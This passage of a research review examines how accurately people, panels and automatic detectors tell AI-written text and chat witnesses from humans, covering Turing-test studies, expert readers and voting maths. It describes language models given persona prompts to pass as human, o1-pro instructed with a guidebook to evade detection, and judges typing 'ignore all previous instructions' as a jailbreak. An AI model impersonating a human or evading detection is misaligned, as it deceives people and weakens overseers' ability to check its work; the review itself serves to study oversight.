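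There is little sign that longer texts are easier to judge. Jakesch and colleagues found no link between a profile's length and how accurately readers judged it. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, a 2024 experiment, people correctly identified the source of questionnaire answers 76% of the time, far better than most results from that period. But each extra word lowered the odds of a correct verdict by 6.1%, so ten extra words would cut the odds nearly in half.

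Accuracy also depends on who the readers are. Most of the 17 admissions readers who judged personal statements for medical school did poorly, and overall accuracy was 56%. Two people who rated similar statements for a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99%. The statements and the AI systems used to write them also differed, so the readers may not explain the whole gap. But other small groups have also done very well, including 19 annotators who averaged 87.6% across nine languages in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026).

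Ramos considered the studies too different to combine into one overall estimate. The closest figure is 58%, an average for personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts, weighted by the number of readers. Only 2 of the 24 estimates for text had intervals entirely above 50%, though the intervals may be too wide because they are based on the number of readers rather than the number of verdicts.

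Counting studies by their conclusions is also rough. In one of the 17 doubtful studies, Fiedler and Döpke (2025) had 63 university lecturers judge excerpts resembling German academic theses. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, so their false-alarm rate was 36% and their d′ was about 0.53. This is weak but better than the d′ of about 0.34 for judges of GPT-4 in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment. If each lecturer is counted as one verdict, the interval for their accuracy is about 48% to 72%, so by that method they could have been guessing.

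*DEDICAITE* reports a similar result, which makes it less plausible that the lecturers in Fiedler and Döpke's study were guessing. Its university teachers judged texts by students and by ChatGPT, and recognised 58% of the AI texts and 72% of the human ones. In both studies, lecturers caught slightly more than half of the AI texts and wrongly suspected roughly a third of the human writers. If one essay in ten came from AI, Fiedler and Döpke's lecturers would be right about only 15% of the essays they flagged.

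### Two experiments from 2026

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) firmly concludes that people cannot tell AI-written news from human-written news. The study collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who used sliders to rate how likely news fragments were to be human-written and, separately, how likely they were to be legitimate. Ratings of the source did not differ significantly between human and AI fragments. The AI fragments came from six older models: three from OpenAI, plus Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, which are small enough for people to run on their own computers.

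The evidence that people can't tell AI text from human text is thin, because about 98% of the fragments came from AI. That leaves about 46 judgments of human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell them apart, which could make people right 57% of the time. The paper also states that 1,054 people each judged at least five fragments, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than it reports.

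The lopsided mix affects the other findings too. People who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately, which Loth and colleagues interpret as a benefit of expertise. But when nearly all the fragments come from AI, more suspicious people will score better whether or not they can tell the difference. Loth and colleagues also report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30. Such fatigue would matter to anyone reviewing AI work all day, but if there were only 2,318 judgments, at most 77 people can have judged 30 fragments each.

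The comparison between the six models is sounder because it doesn't depend on the human fragments. Average ratings for all six were close to the middle of the scale, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Readers rated text from small free models about as human as text from GPT-4o, so a person who wants to pass off AI news as human doesn't need the best model.

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, used a better design for estimating how well people do. Their 500 texts covered ten genres, and exactly half were by people. After low-quality responses were removed, 214 participants had given 7,943 verdicts. They were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards "human". Even if each person counted only once, the confidence interval would run from about 52% to 66%, which is above chance. These readers could therefore tell the texts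 apart to some extent, but their sensitivity was low, with a d′ of about 0.46.

Participants found structured and factual formats easier to judge than more complex genres, and their accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. They tended to answer "AI" when a text seemed monotonous or incoherent, but choosing such reasons from a list barely affected their accuracy. Practice also barely helped, with a learning effect of 0.1–0.2%. Two automatic detectors reached 88% on the same collection of texts, so the texts contained far more evidence of their source than the readers used.

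## Testing judges in live conversation

In a live conversation, a judge can look for evidence by pressing a witness who dodges a question or by asking something unexpected, whereas a reader has only the evidence in the text. Conversation is therefore the fairer test of an overseer who can question an AI system before accepting its work.

### Games with one witness

In 2023 the company AI21 Labs released a Turing test as an online game, and over 1.5 million people played it in the first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with another player or a bot, in messages of up to 100 characters, and then guessed whether they had been talking to a human or a bot. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that players were right 68% of the time overall, recognising 60% of the bots and 73% of the humans.

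The three figures fit together only if about 62% of the partners were human, in which case a player who answered "human" every time would have scored 62%, only six points below the reported 68%. However, the paper also reports that at least half of the partners were AI, which is inconsistent with that share. Players did have some skill, with a d′ of about 0.87. But the verdicts on humans are hard to interpret because many players imitated a bot for fun. "As an AI language model" was among the most common phrases in messages from humans.

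*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) points to other weaknesses. Two minutes leave little time for a hard question and a follow-up. Players were both judges and witnesses, so they spent part of the game trying to show that they were human. The game also had no weak program such as ELIZA for comparison, so nobody could tell how many players were paying attention.

Their own public test lasted up to five minutes per game, had only one of the two participants judge, and included ELIZA. In the 4,730 games they analysed, judges took real people for human 66% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time. They took GPT-4 for human between 6% and 49.7% of the time, depending on the prompt, though the 6% comes from only 18 games. The best prompt, used in 855 games, told GPT-4 to be young, sassy and brief, to type mostly in lower case, and to be bad at maths. With a prompt borrowed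 from *Human or Not?*, GPT-4 did no better than ELIZA.

In 2024, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people for a controlled experiment that used a revised version of the winning prompt. Judges took real people for human in 67% of games, GPT-4 in 54%, the older GPT-3.5 in half, and ELIZA in 22%. When Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with students and the newer GPT-4o, judges took the AI for human more often than they did real people, 77% to 71%. The first group had a slight ability to tell GPT-4 from a person, but the students showed no such ability with GPT-4o.

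### Games with two witnesses

Comparing a human and a machine side by side should help judges tell them apart, as it does with pairs of texts. In earlier three-party tests, one of them untimed, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. (The trial with Witness A comes from the 2025 preprint of the same work.) Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. As judges, they met one AI witness per round: GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, LLaMa-3.1 (a large model from Meta) with the same prompt, one of those two models without it, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. The AI witnesses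 waited before replying, longer for longer messages, so that speed wouldn't give them away.

The models without the persona prompt still got some help. Their instructions told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human, and supplied recent news and the details of the study that human participants would know. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes, and the AI witnesses had these win rates:

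| AI witness | Students | Online participants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Students did better than online participants against every AI witness. They shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang, but their advantage held for nearly every kind of question. But they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in about seven out of ten games.

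Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 15-minute games that judges could not end early. The 205 online participants played 396 games and sent nearly three times as many messages per game as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%.

The extra time may have helped a little. Among online participants, LLaMa-3.1's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.1 for each), but both systems did worse in the longer games. Judges with 15 minutes were still right only 44% of the time against LLaMa-3.1 (95% interval about 36% to 52%), so they were unlikely to be much better than guessing.

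### What a win rate above 50% adds

By the usual standard, an AI passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Like any result near chance, a pass can also result from bored judges or too small an experiment, and ELIZA's low scores only partly rule out these explanations. The students chose LLaMa-3.1 as the human in 45% of its games, which counts as a pass. But with only 108 games, the confidence interval for their accuracy is about 45% to 64%, so they may have had some useful skill.

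Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than boredom or a small sample can explain. The 95% interval runs from about 67% to 78%, and no judge contributed more than one verdict to the figure. To choose the machine that often, judges must have noticed some difference between the witnesses and taken it as evidence that the machine was the human, as the poetry readers did. The formula for pairs gives a d′ of about −0.86.

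Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they evidently responded to it differently than to the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not make it a failure in a test of indistinguishability, because votes between two real people would not split evenly either. Some people come across as more human than others. Judges can only compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a human better than most of the participants did. The human witnesses might have done as well as the model if they too had been instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

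Some of the verdicts on ELIZA support this explanation. Several people who chose the 1960s program over a human being had thought about their choice, explaining that the witness was sarcastic or that an AI would not be so rude. They expected an AI to be polite, probably because they had used polite assistants, and ELIZA's clumsy replies did not fit that expectation.

### What judges asked and what worked

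Judges in the three-party games could question the witnesses freely, and most chose to chat. They made small talk about jobs, hobbies or what the witness had done that day in 61% of the games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether a witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, the sort of question Turing had imagined, in only 12%.

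Some of the most accurate judges typed nonsense or said something bizarre. Others tried to override the model's instructions with a line like "ignore all previous instructions", a trick known as a jailbreak. Both approaches were rare. Jones and Bergen caution that the tricks may not have caused the success, because the people who thought of them may have been better judges. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective. Models can imitate descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because they are trained on a vast amount of writing about such experiences.

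In the 2024 experiment, judges who asked about human experiences were right in 75% of their games, compared with about 60% for all judges. The figure was 78% for those who asked about logic or maths and 80% for those who accused the witness of being an AI. However, about three-quarters of the witnesses were AIs, so a judge who always answered "AI" would have been right about 75% of the time. These judges may therefore have done better partly because they were more inclined to answer "AI".

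*Human or Not?* is more informative on this point because it gives separate figures for bots and humans. On average, players recognised 73% of humans and 60% of bots. Players who brought up social media trends recognised 80% of humans but only 55% of bots, so the main difference was that they answered "human" more often. Players who asked for things that an AI would normally refuse to do recognised more of both (75% of humans and 65% of bots), and so did players who were rude or vulgar. Their d′ was around 1.05, compared with 0.87 for everyone. These players also chose their own tactics, so the figures can't show that rudeness would help someone else.

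When judges in the three-party games explained their verdicts, 27% of the reasons concerned a witness's language and 23% the flow of the conversation. Many judges cited only a feeling. The most accurate verdicts rested on how a witness handled questions or on a gap in the witness's knowledge. A model has to hide most of its knowledge to pass as human. One judge chose a witness as the human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

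Language was a much worse guide in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 three-party games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 as the AI witness. They expected judges to identify the AI, since models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. After each pair of answers, the judges said which witness seemed human and why. Sixteen judges cited colloquial language, in a total of 23 assessments, and always as a sign of a human. They were right in two of those assessments, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. If the cue had been useless, a split at least as lopsided as 2 to 15 would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tries.

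In one exchange, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what people think. The judge decided that the second witness was the human because it had left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form, but it was the AI. The first answer was more specific and more personal, but the judge relied on style rather than content. Judges who relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, did somewhat better than chance.

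### Judges who could only read or listen

If asking questions helps people tell humans from AI, those who only read the conversation afterwards should do worse. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 109 students transcripts from Jones and Bergen's first public test. Each student read 50 of the 500 transcripts, half of them with human witnesses. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the people who had held the conversations. The students judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 78% of its transcripts and real people to be human in 58% of theirs.

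The comparison is imperfect because the live judges were volunteers who had found the game on social media, while the readers were undergraduates working through 50 transcripts for course credit. Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could explain some of the gap. Inattention is a poor explanation, though, because the readers recognised humans and ELIZA about as well as the live judges did, and were worse only at recognising the language models. Unlike the readers, the live judges could also see how long a witness took to reply.

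Readers were less accurate on longer transcripts. The original judges could stop as soon as they felt sure, so the short transcripts were probably the ones where something had given the witness away. The transcripts also held evidence that most readers missed. A program sorted 69% of them correctly by measuring how much more probable the witness's wording was than slight variations on it, although Rathi and colleagues chose its cut-off using the same transcripts. Readers improved slightly as they went along, without feedback. Many said they had started by looking for formal language and good grammar, and later came to suspect forced slang.

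Listeners who can't ask questions may still do well if the evidence is plain enough. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine speech-to-speech AI systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They mixed these recordings, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long, with conversations between humans and dialogues read by speech synthesisers. In an online game, 397 people gave 2,968 verdicts and were right 73% of the time. They recognised 84% of the AI systems' recordings and 70% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 1.5, and mistook none of the nine for a human more than 31% of the time.

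People recognised the machines mostly by how they sounded. When Li and colleagues had people rate 18 features of the recordings, the AI systems came close to humans on logic and on remembering what the other speaker had said. They scored much lower on rhythm, stress and emotional tone, and they agreed and apologised too readily. Developers can fix these faults, and the systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the 73% may not last. The result does show that ordinary people can distinguish humans from machines quite well when they know what a human sounds like, although in text a machine can use slang as convincingly as a person.

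### Objections to the three-party result

Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses at once. The 15-minute games partly answer this objection, since judges still failed to beat chance against either language model. The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In those games, 47% of the final verdicts were correct, 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided. But the sample was small. Excluding the undecided verdicts, judges were right 17 times out of 33, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass, but they didn't include a weak system to check that their judges could catch one. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or several hours, which would be closer to the conditions of a long-running fraud, or of an overseer who works with the same system every day.

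Another objection to the persona prompt is that the researchers passed the test and the model merely followed their script. Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some sort, and that a model with none would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt. And a script that only avoids obvious mistakes would not be enough to win, because the AI has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to win.

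These replies are convincing about the test itself, but the choice of prompt affects how the result can be used. Jones and Bergen selected the persona prompt and the two models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the 73% describes judges facing the best imitator the researchers could find. That is the right figure for someone worried about a deliberate impostor. Against GPT-4.5 without the persona, judges were right 64% of the time. In UC San Diego's article about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models may be able to seem human without being able to work out how.

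The Finnish experiment casts some doubt on this. Segersven and Henttonen described their study to a model and asked it to write the prompt. Without being told which habits would reveal it as an AI, the model produced instructions to answer briefly, hesitate now and then, forget details, and avoid lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only a rule that each answer should be about as long as the human's. They concede that this rule may have helped the AI, since judges could no longer notice that one witness always wrote more.

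The judges were also laypeople, with no training and no reward for being right. This fits Turing's test, which calls for an average interrogator, but it limits what we can infer about overseers, whom an organisation can select and train. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy in the three-party games or in their 2024 experiment. In their first public test, however, people who knew more about the models did better, as did those who had played more games. Among Li and colleagues' listeners, accuracy rose from 64% for those least familiar with AI to 79% for the most familiar. All these measures of experience except the number of games played were self-reported, and knowing something about chatbots does not make someone an expert interrogator.

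Jones and Bergen recruited no such experts, but they suggest testing specialists in AI and psychology next, along with judges who get feedback or a bonus. An earlier Turing test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen cite, gives a hint of what expertise might do. The model handled climbing slang and facts fluently but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge who had never climbed would have had trouble thinking to ask about these topics, and even more trouble recognising a bad answer.

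## Finding out whether the text or the judge is at fault

When a judge mistakes a machine for a person, either the text contained no evidence that a machine wrote it, or the judge missed or misread the evidence. An accuracy score alone doesn't show which happened. The difference matters to anyone who relies on human judges, because training them or choosing better ones can help if they are overlooking evidence, but nobody can beat chance if there is none.

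### Comparing the cues in the text with the cues people use

Zhao and colleagues designed an experiment to tell whether the text or the judge is at fault. They took eight short stories from a psychological test of how well people understand other minds. Each story involves something like a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding, and ends with a question about what a character was thinking or doing. People and GPT-4 answered the questions, and a later round used new people and GPT-5. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify a source by its mistakes, and paired each AI answer with a human answer about the same story.

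Each of 3,824 online participants then judged a single pair. Half had to find the AI's answer and half the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged pairs, each with answers from its own generation.

To measure the evidence in the text, Zhao and colleagues scored every answer on 12 features that judges had mentioned when explaining their choices, such as length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition and amount of detail. A simple classifier used the differences between the two answers in a pair to predict which one a human had written. The weight it gave each feature shows how strongly that feature indicated a human or an AI. Zhao and colleagues then fitted a second model to the same features to predict which answer the judges would pick. Its weights show which features the judges' choices depended on, whether or not the judges knew it.

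The two sets of weights can then be compared:

alignment = Σeᵢrᵢ / (√Σeᵢ² × √Σrᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the weight of feature i in the classifier and rᵢ is its weight in the model of the judges. Alignment is 1 if judges weighed every feature in the right direction and proportion, around 0 if their weights were unrelated to the right ones, and −1 if they used the right features but read each one in the wrong direction. A second measure, overlap, ignores direction, so it shows only whether judges relied on the informative features.

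| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| People's d′, asked to find the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People's d′, asked to find the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| AI judge's d′, asked to find the AI answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| AI judge's d′, asked to find the human answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

Zhao and colleagues left out the usual √2 adjustment for pairs, so their d′ values are about 1.4 times as high as those from other paired experiments. By a rough conversion, people looking for the AI's answer were right 75% of the time with GPT-4 and about 65% with GPT-5. For people looking for the human's answer, accuracy fell from just over 70% to about 55%.

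Some of the decline comes from the text. The classifier also did worse on GPT-5's answers, by more than chance would easily explain, so those answers were closer to human ones. But the classifier was still right 92.5% of the time, and human judges had become worse at using the remaining evidence. Their alignment fell from 0.78 to 0.62 when they were looking for the AI, and from 0.70 to 0.35 when they were looking for the human. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges correctly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer unusually long, but judges still relied on length and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which had become more informative.

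The gap between the two tasks is further evidence that the judges are at fault. Every pair had one human answer and one AI answer, so finding one also identified the other. People did much worse when asked to find the human answer, even though the texts were the same.

GPT-4 made a more extreme version of this mistake. As a judge, it favored longer answers whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. When asked to find the human, its overlap was 0.84 and its alignment was −0.76, so it was using informative features but drawing the wrong conclusion from them.

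The classifier had an advantage over the participants because it learned from pairs labelled with the right answer, while each participant saw one pair and got no feedback. Its 92.5% is therefore what a reader could achieve after learning to weigh those 12 features, and a reader who noticed other features might do better. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison because, like the participants, it had no labelled examples. Its d′ was about 2 in both tasks, and the highest possible under this scoring method was about 2.6. However, GPT-5 was judging its own model's writing, so the style may have been familiar.

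GPT-5's explanations matched its choices less well than people's did. It said that detail and an analytical tone were signs of AI, but it was more likely to judge a text human if it had either quality. Someone who used GPT-5 as a judge would have got accurate verdicts with partly inaccurate reasons.

### What automatic detectors find, and where they fail

Newer models can detect AI writing in much more varied material, including text from other companies' models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models one document at a time and asked who had written it. The 36,427 documents came from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. The models had no tools, no sample texts and no special training for the task.

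Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people, a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged none of those human texts. One of the study's authors works for the company that makes Pangram. Carbon's d′ is above 5, while the readers of Kalashnikova and colleagues' 500 texts scored 0.46. If 100 texts out of 2,000 came from AI, Carbon would flag about 97 of them and probably none of the human ones.

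Part of that gap may come from the material. Documents in these collections averaged 751 words, much longer than the passages in many experiments on people, and most of the AI-written ones weren't meant to fool anyone. But Kalashnikova and colleagues' detectors also did far better than people on the same texts.

Comparing older and newer models is more revealing. Desai and colleagues gave the same 860 documents to 72 models released since July 2024. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, 94%. Because the documents were the same, the improvement came entirely from the models. GPT-4o's score alone might have suggested that the texts held almost no sign of their origin. A person's or model's failure to tell who wrote a text is therefore weak evidence that the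 text holds no sign of its origin.

Many of the documents were public before the models' training ended, so the models could have seen them with their sources attached. This seems to have made little difference, because accuracy on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction.

The results are less clear for recent news. Frontier models flagged as AI-written between 0.5% and 5% of new articles that Pangram had classed as human. Nobody could check who wrote the flagged articles, so the models may have raised false alarms or Pangram may have missed AI text.

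Detection is also much harder when a person and an AI have both worked on a text. Desai and colleagues therefore asked separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. When a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or edited the prose, the best models recognised the AI's part in 81% to 83% of the full collection. Some of the misses are hard to call mistakes, because the collections count any human text that has passed through an AI as AI prose, and in the lightest edits the AI changed a median of only 2% of the words.

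A person can also put an AI's ideas into their own words. Carbon identified the prose as human in all 50 short stories of this kind, but detected that the ideas came from AI in only 31. Claude Fable 5.2 detected this in 49, which suggests that here too the evidence was in the text and weaker readers missed it. The sample is small, however, and short stories are weak evidence about arguments or reports.

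Detectors often can't distinguish text that AI polished from text that AI wrote entirely. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector for mathematical and scientific writing whose threshold was set so that only 0.005% of purely human texts should trigger it. The detector still flagged 17% to 42% of peer reviews that people had written and then polished with AI. *MixDetect* (2026) points out that most detectors give one label or score for a whole text and can't show how much AI contributed to each part. Detectors respond to style, which is only a sign of who wrote something, so professional editing by humans can also affect the verdict, as *Style as a Confound* (2026) found with academic manuscripts.

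Text written entirely by a current model usually contains plenty of evidence that an AI wrote it. Text that a person and an AI both worked on often contains evidence that an AI was involved, but not enough for today's detectors to reliably tell what the AI did. When people do no better than chance on purely AI-written text, the fault is mostly theirs, so it makes sense to ask whether some people do better.

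### People who do much better

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired freelancers to read 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one, but the readers never saw the titles. The readers labelled each article as human or AI and wrote a paragraph explaining their verdict, and they were never told which verdicts were wrong.

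Four of the freelancers didn't use language models for writing. They flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and 51.7% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.13. Five others often used AI for writing or editing. They flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 4.0% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.2.

The non-experts looked at vocabulary, grammar and tone, as the experts did, but often misread them. They took any unusual word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, and they suspected that any text with a neutral tone was AI-written.

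The five experts then judged four more sets of 60 articles. The AI articles in these sets came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from GPT-4o with every sentence paraphrased, from OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and from o1-pro with instructions to avoid detection. For those instructions, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, then gave the model a guidebook based on the lists. The table shows the share of AI articles each expert caught, with false alarms across all five sets in the last column.

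| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| Expert 2 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 12.0% |
| Expert 3 | 86.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Expert 4 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 1.3% |
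| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |

The experts' majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, a piece by o1-pro that three of the five took for human writing. Expert 4 alone made 13 mistakes. Five verdicts at an average of $2.82 each cost about $14 per article, while GPT-6.1 Sol, one of Desai and colleagues' leading models, costs less than three cents per document.

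This skill isn't necessarily permanent. Expert 3, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT every day, got all 60 verdicts right in the Claude set, but then caught only 5 of o1-pro's 30 ordinary articles and none of the 30 it wrote to avoid detection. Expert 3 had come to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them often. In the last set, Expert 3 was right 48% of the time, which looks like guessing but came from consistently following a rule that had stopped working and calling almost every article human.

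### How selection widens the gap

The contrast between the experts and non-experts doesn't show that using AI for writing generally turns people into good judges, because Russell and colleagues chose their experts partly by how well they judged. In a pilot study with five people, the one who edited AI text every day did almost perfectly. They then recruited ten more people who worked as writers or editors, often used language models and had edited AI text. These recruits first judged five articles that most of the pilot group had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the 60 articles, and four of those five reached the required 90%. The other six recruits had similar backgrounds but didn't qualify.

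So the experts' high score on the GPT-4o articles was partly guaranteed, because anyone who scored below 90% on them didn't count as an expert. Expert 3 just qualified, with 54 out of 60. The later sets are better evidence because the experts had already been chosen. On the Claude and paraphrased articles, they still caught about 94% of the AI texts on average, so their high scores on the first set weren't just luck. The experiment shows that such people exist and that a short test can find them, but ten recruits are too few to show how common they are, even among people who edit AI text for a living.

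Other evidence suggests that using chatbots isn't enough. One of the four non-experts used several language models every day, but worked in finance and operations. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week did better at finding GPT-5's answer, and they relied on punctuation and typing errors instead of length. But they did no better at finding the human's answer, and when GPT-4 had written the AI answers, they did no better at either task. Jones and Bergen also found no advantage for frequent users in their three-party games.

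Knowing the subject seems to help even less. Ramos lists an experiment in which eight experienced peer reviewers struggled to tell AI abstracts about shoulder and elbow surgery from real ones. In another, seven university instructors were close to chance at identifying questions a machine had written for students. Knowing a field well helps people judge whether a claim is plausible, but it doesn't teach them how AI writes.

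Wang, Xing and colleagues chose judges even more deliberately in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, to find out how well people can do at best. Their 19 annotators were researchers and practitioners who worked with language models, and all judged texts in their native language. Even the undergraduates had a year or two of research experience in detecting AI text. The annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets in nine languages, while lay readers in the larger studies scored between chance and 66%.

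The annotators said human writing had more specific names, numbers and dates, more local and cultural references, and more variety in length and structure. When Wang and colleagues described these differences to the models and asked them to write accordingly, the new texts fully or partly closed the gap in more than half the cases. Such cues will therefore probably become less reliable over time.

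Selection probably explains much of the gap between these annotators and lay readers, but not all of it. Most of the annotators saw a human text and an AI text side by side, which is easier than judging one text alone. If all the results had come from pairs, 87.6% would mean a d′ of about 1.6, which corresponds to about 79% accuracy on single texts. For some datasets, annotators also saw labelled examples before they started. Because no lay readers judged the same texts, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap is due to the people and how much to the material.

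Accuracy varied with the material. Scores were between 98% and 100% for answers from a Chinese question-and-answer site, but an Arabic speaker judging single tweets in several dialects scored 50.1%, and a Vietnamese speaker judging pairs of Wikipedia articles scored 50.7%. Both sets may have contained little evidence of who wrote the text, because the tweets were short and models are trained on so much of Wikipedia that they imitate it well. But most of the datasets had only one annotator, and without a classifier like Zhao and colleagues' we can't tell whether that person missed something. Even experts aren't reliably accurate. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which six experts judging Reddit posts and research abstracts scored between 41% and 94%.

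So some people can be very good at telling AI text from human text even if people on average can't do it. An organisation that picks its overseers can look for these people, provided that it tests candidates directly. A job title or a habit of using chatbots is a poor substitute for a test. Expert 3's collapse shows that the test also has to be repeated with each new model.

### What a panel can add

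Asking several people and taking the majority view is another way to get more out of imperfect judges. If five judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 84%. The gain is much smaller for judges who are barely better than chance, and a panel of judges who are usually wrong does worse than any one of them:

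| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% |

Matching five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would take about 100 who are each right 55% of the time, so finding better judges is usually more useful than finding more of them. Russell and colleagues' non-experts were right about 52.5% of the time, and five independent judges that accurate would together reach only about 55%.

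*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, gives two conditions for majority voting to work: each judge must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. The second condition is hard to meet when readers rely on the same invalid cues, as Jakesch and colleagues' participants did, because they are likely to be wrong about the same texts.

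Suppose a popular cue is correct in 80% of texts and misleading in the other 20%. Each judge is right 80% of the time when the cue is correct and 30% of the time when it misleads, or 70% of the time overall. The majority vote of five judges is right 94% of the time on texts with a correct cue, but only 16% of the time on misleading ones, so the panel makes the judges' shared mistake more often than a single judge would. Overall, the panel is right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if the judges' errors were independent. Adding more judges would hardly help, because a very large panel would get nearly every misleading text wrong and so be right about 80% of the time.

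The judges do worse if somebody chooses texts to exploit the cue. If the cue misled them in half the texts, each judge would be right 55% of the time, and so would the panel of five.

Studies of AI judges have measured how much information a panel loses when its judges share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten language models as judges and found an average error correlation of 0.21. By the same formula that corrects for several verdicts from one judge, ten such judges provide only as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. The most accurate models had a higher correlation, 0.56, and made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model did better than the majority because the other models were less accurate and mostly repeated one another's votes. Human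 panels may have higher or lower correlations, but the same formula applies to them.

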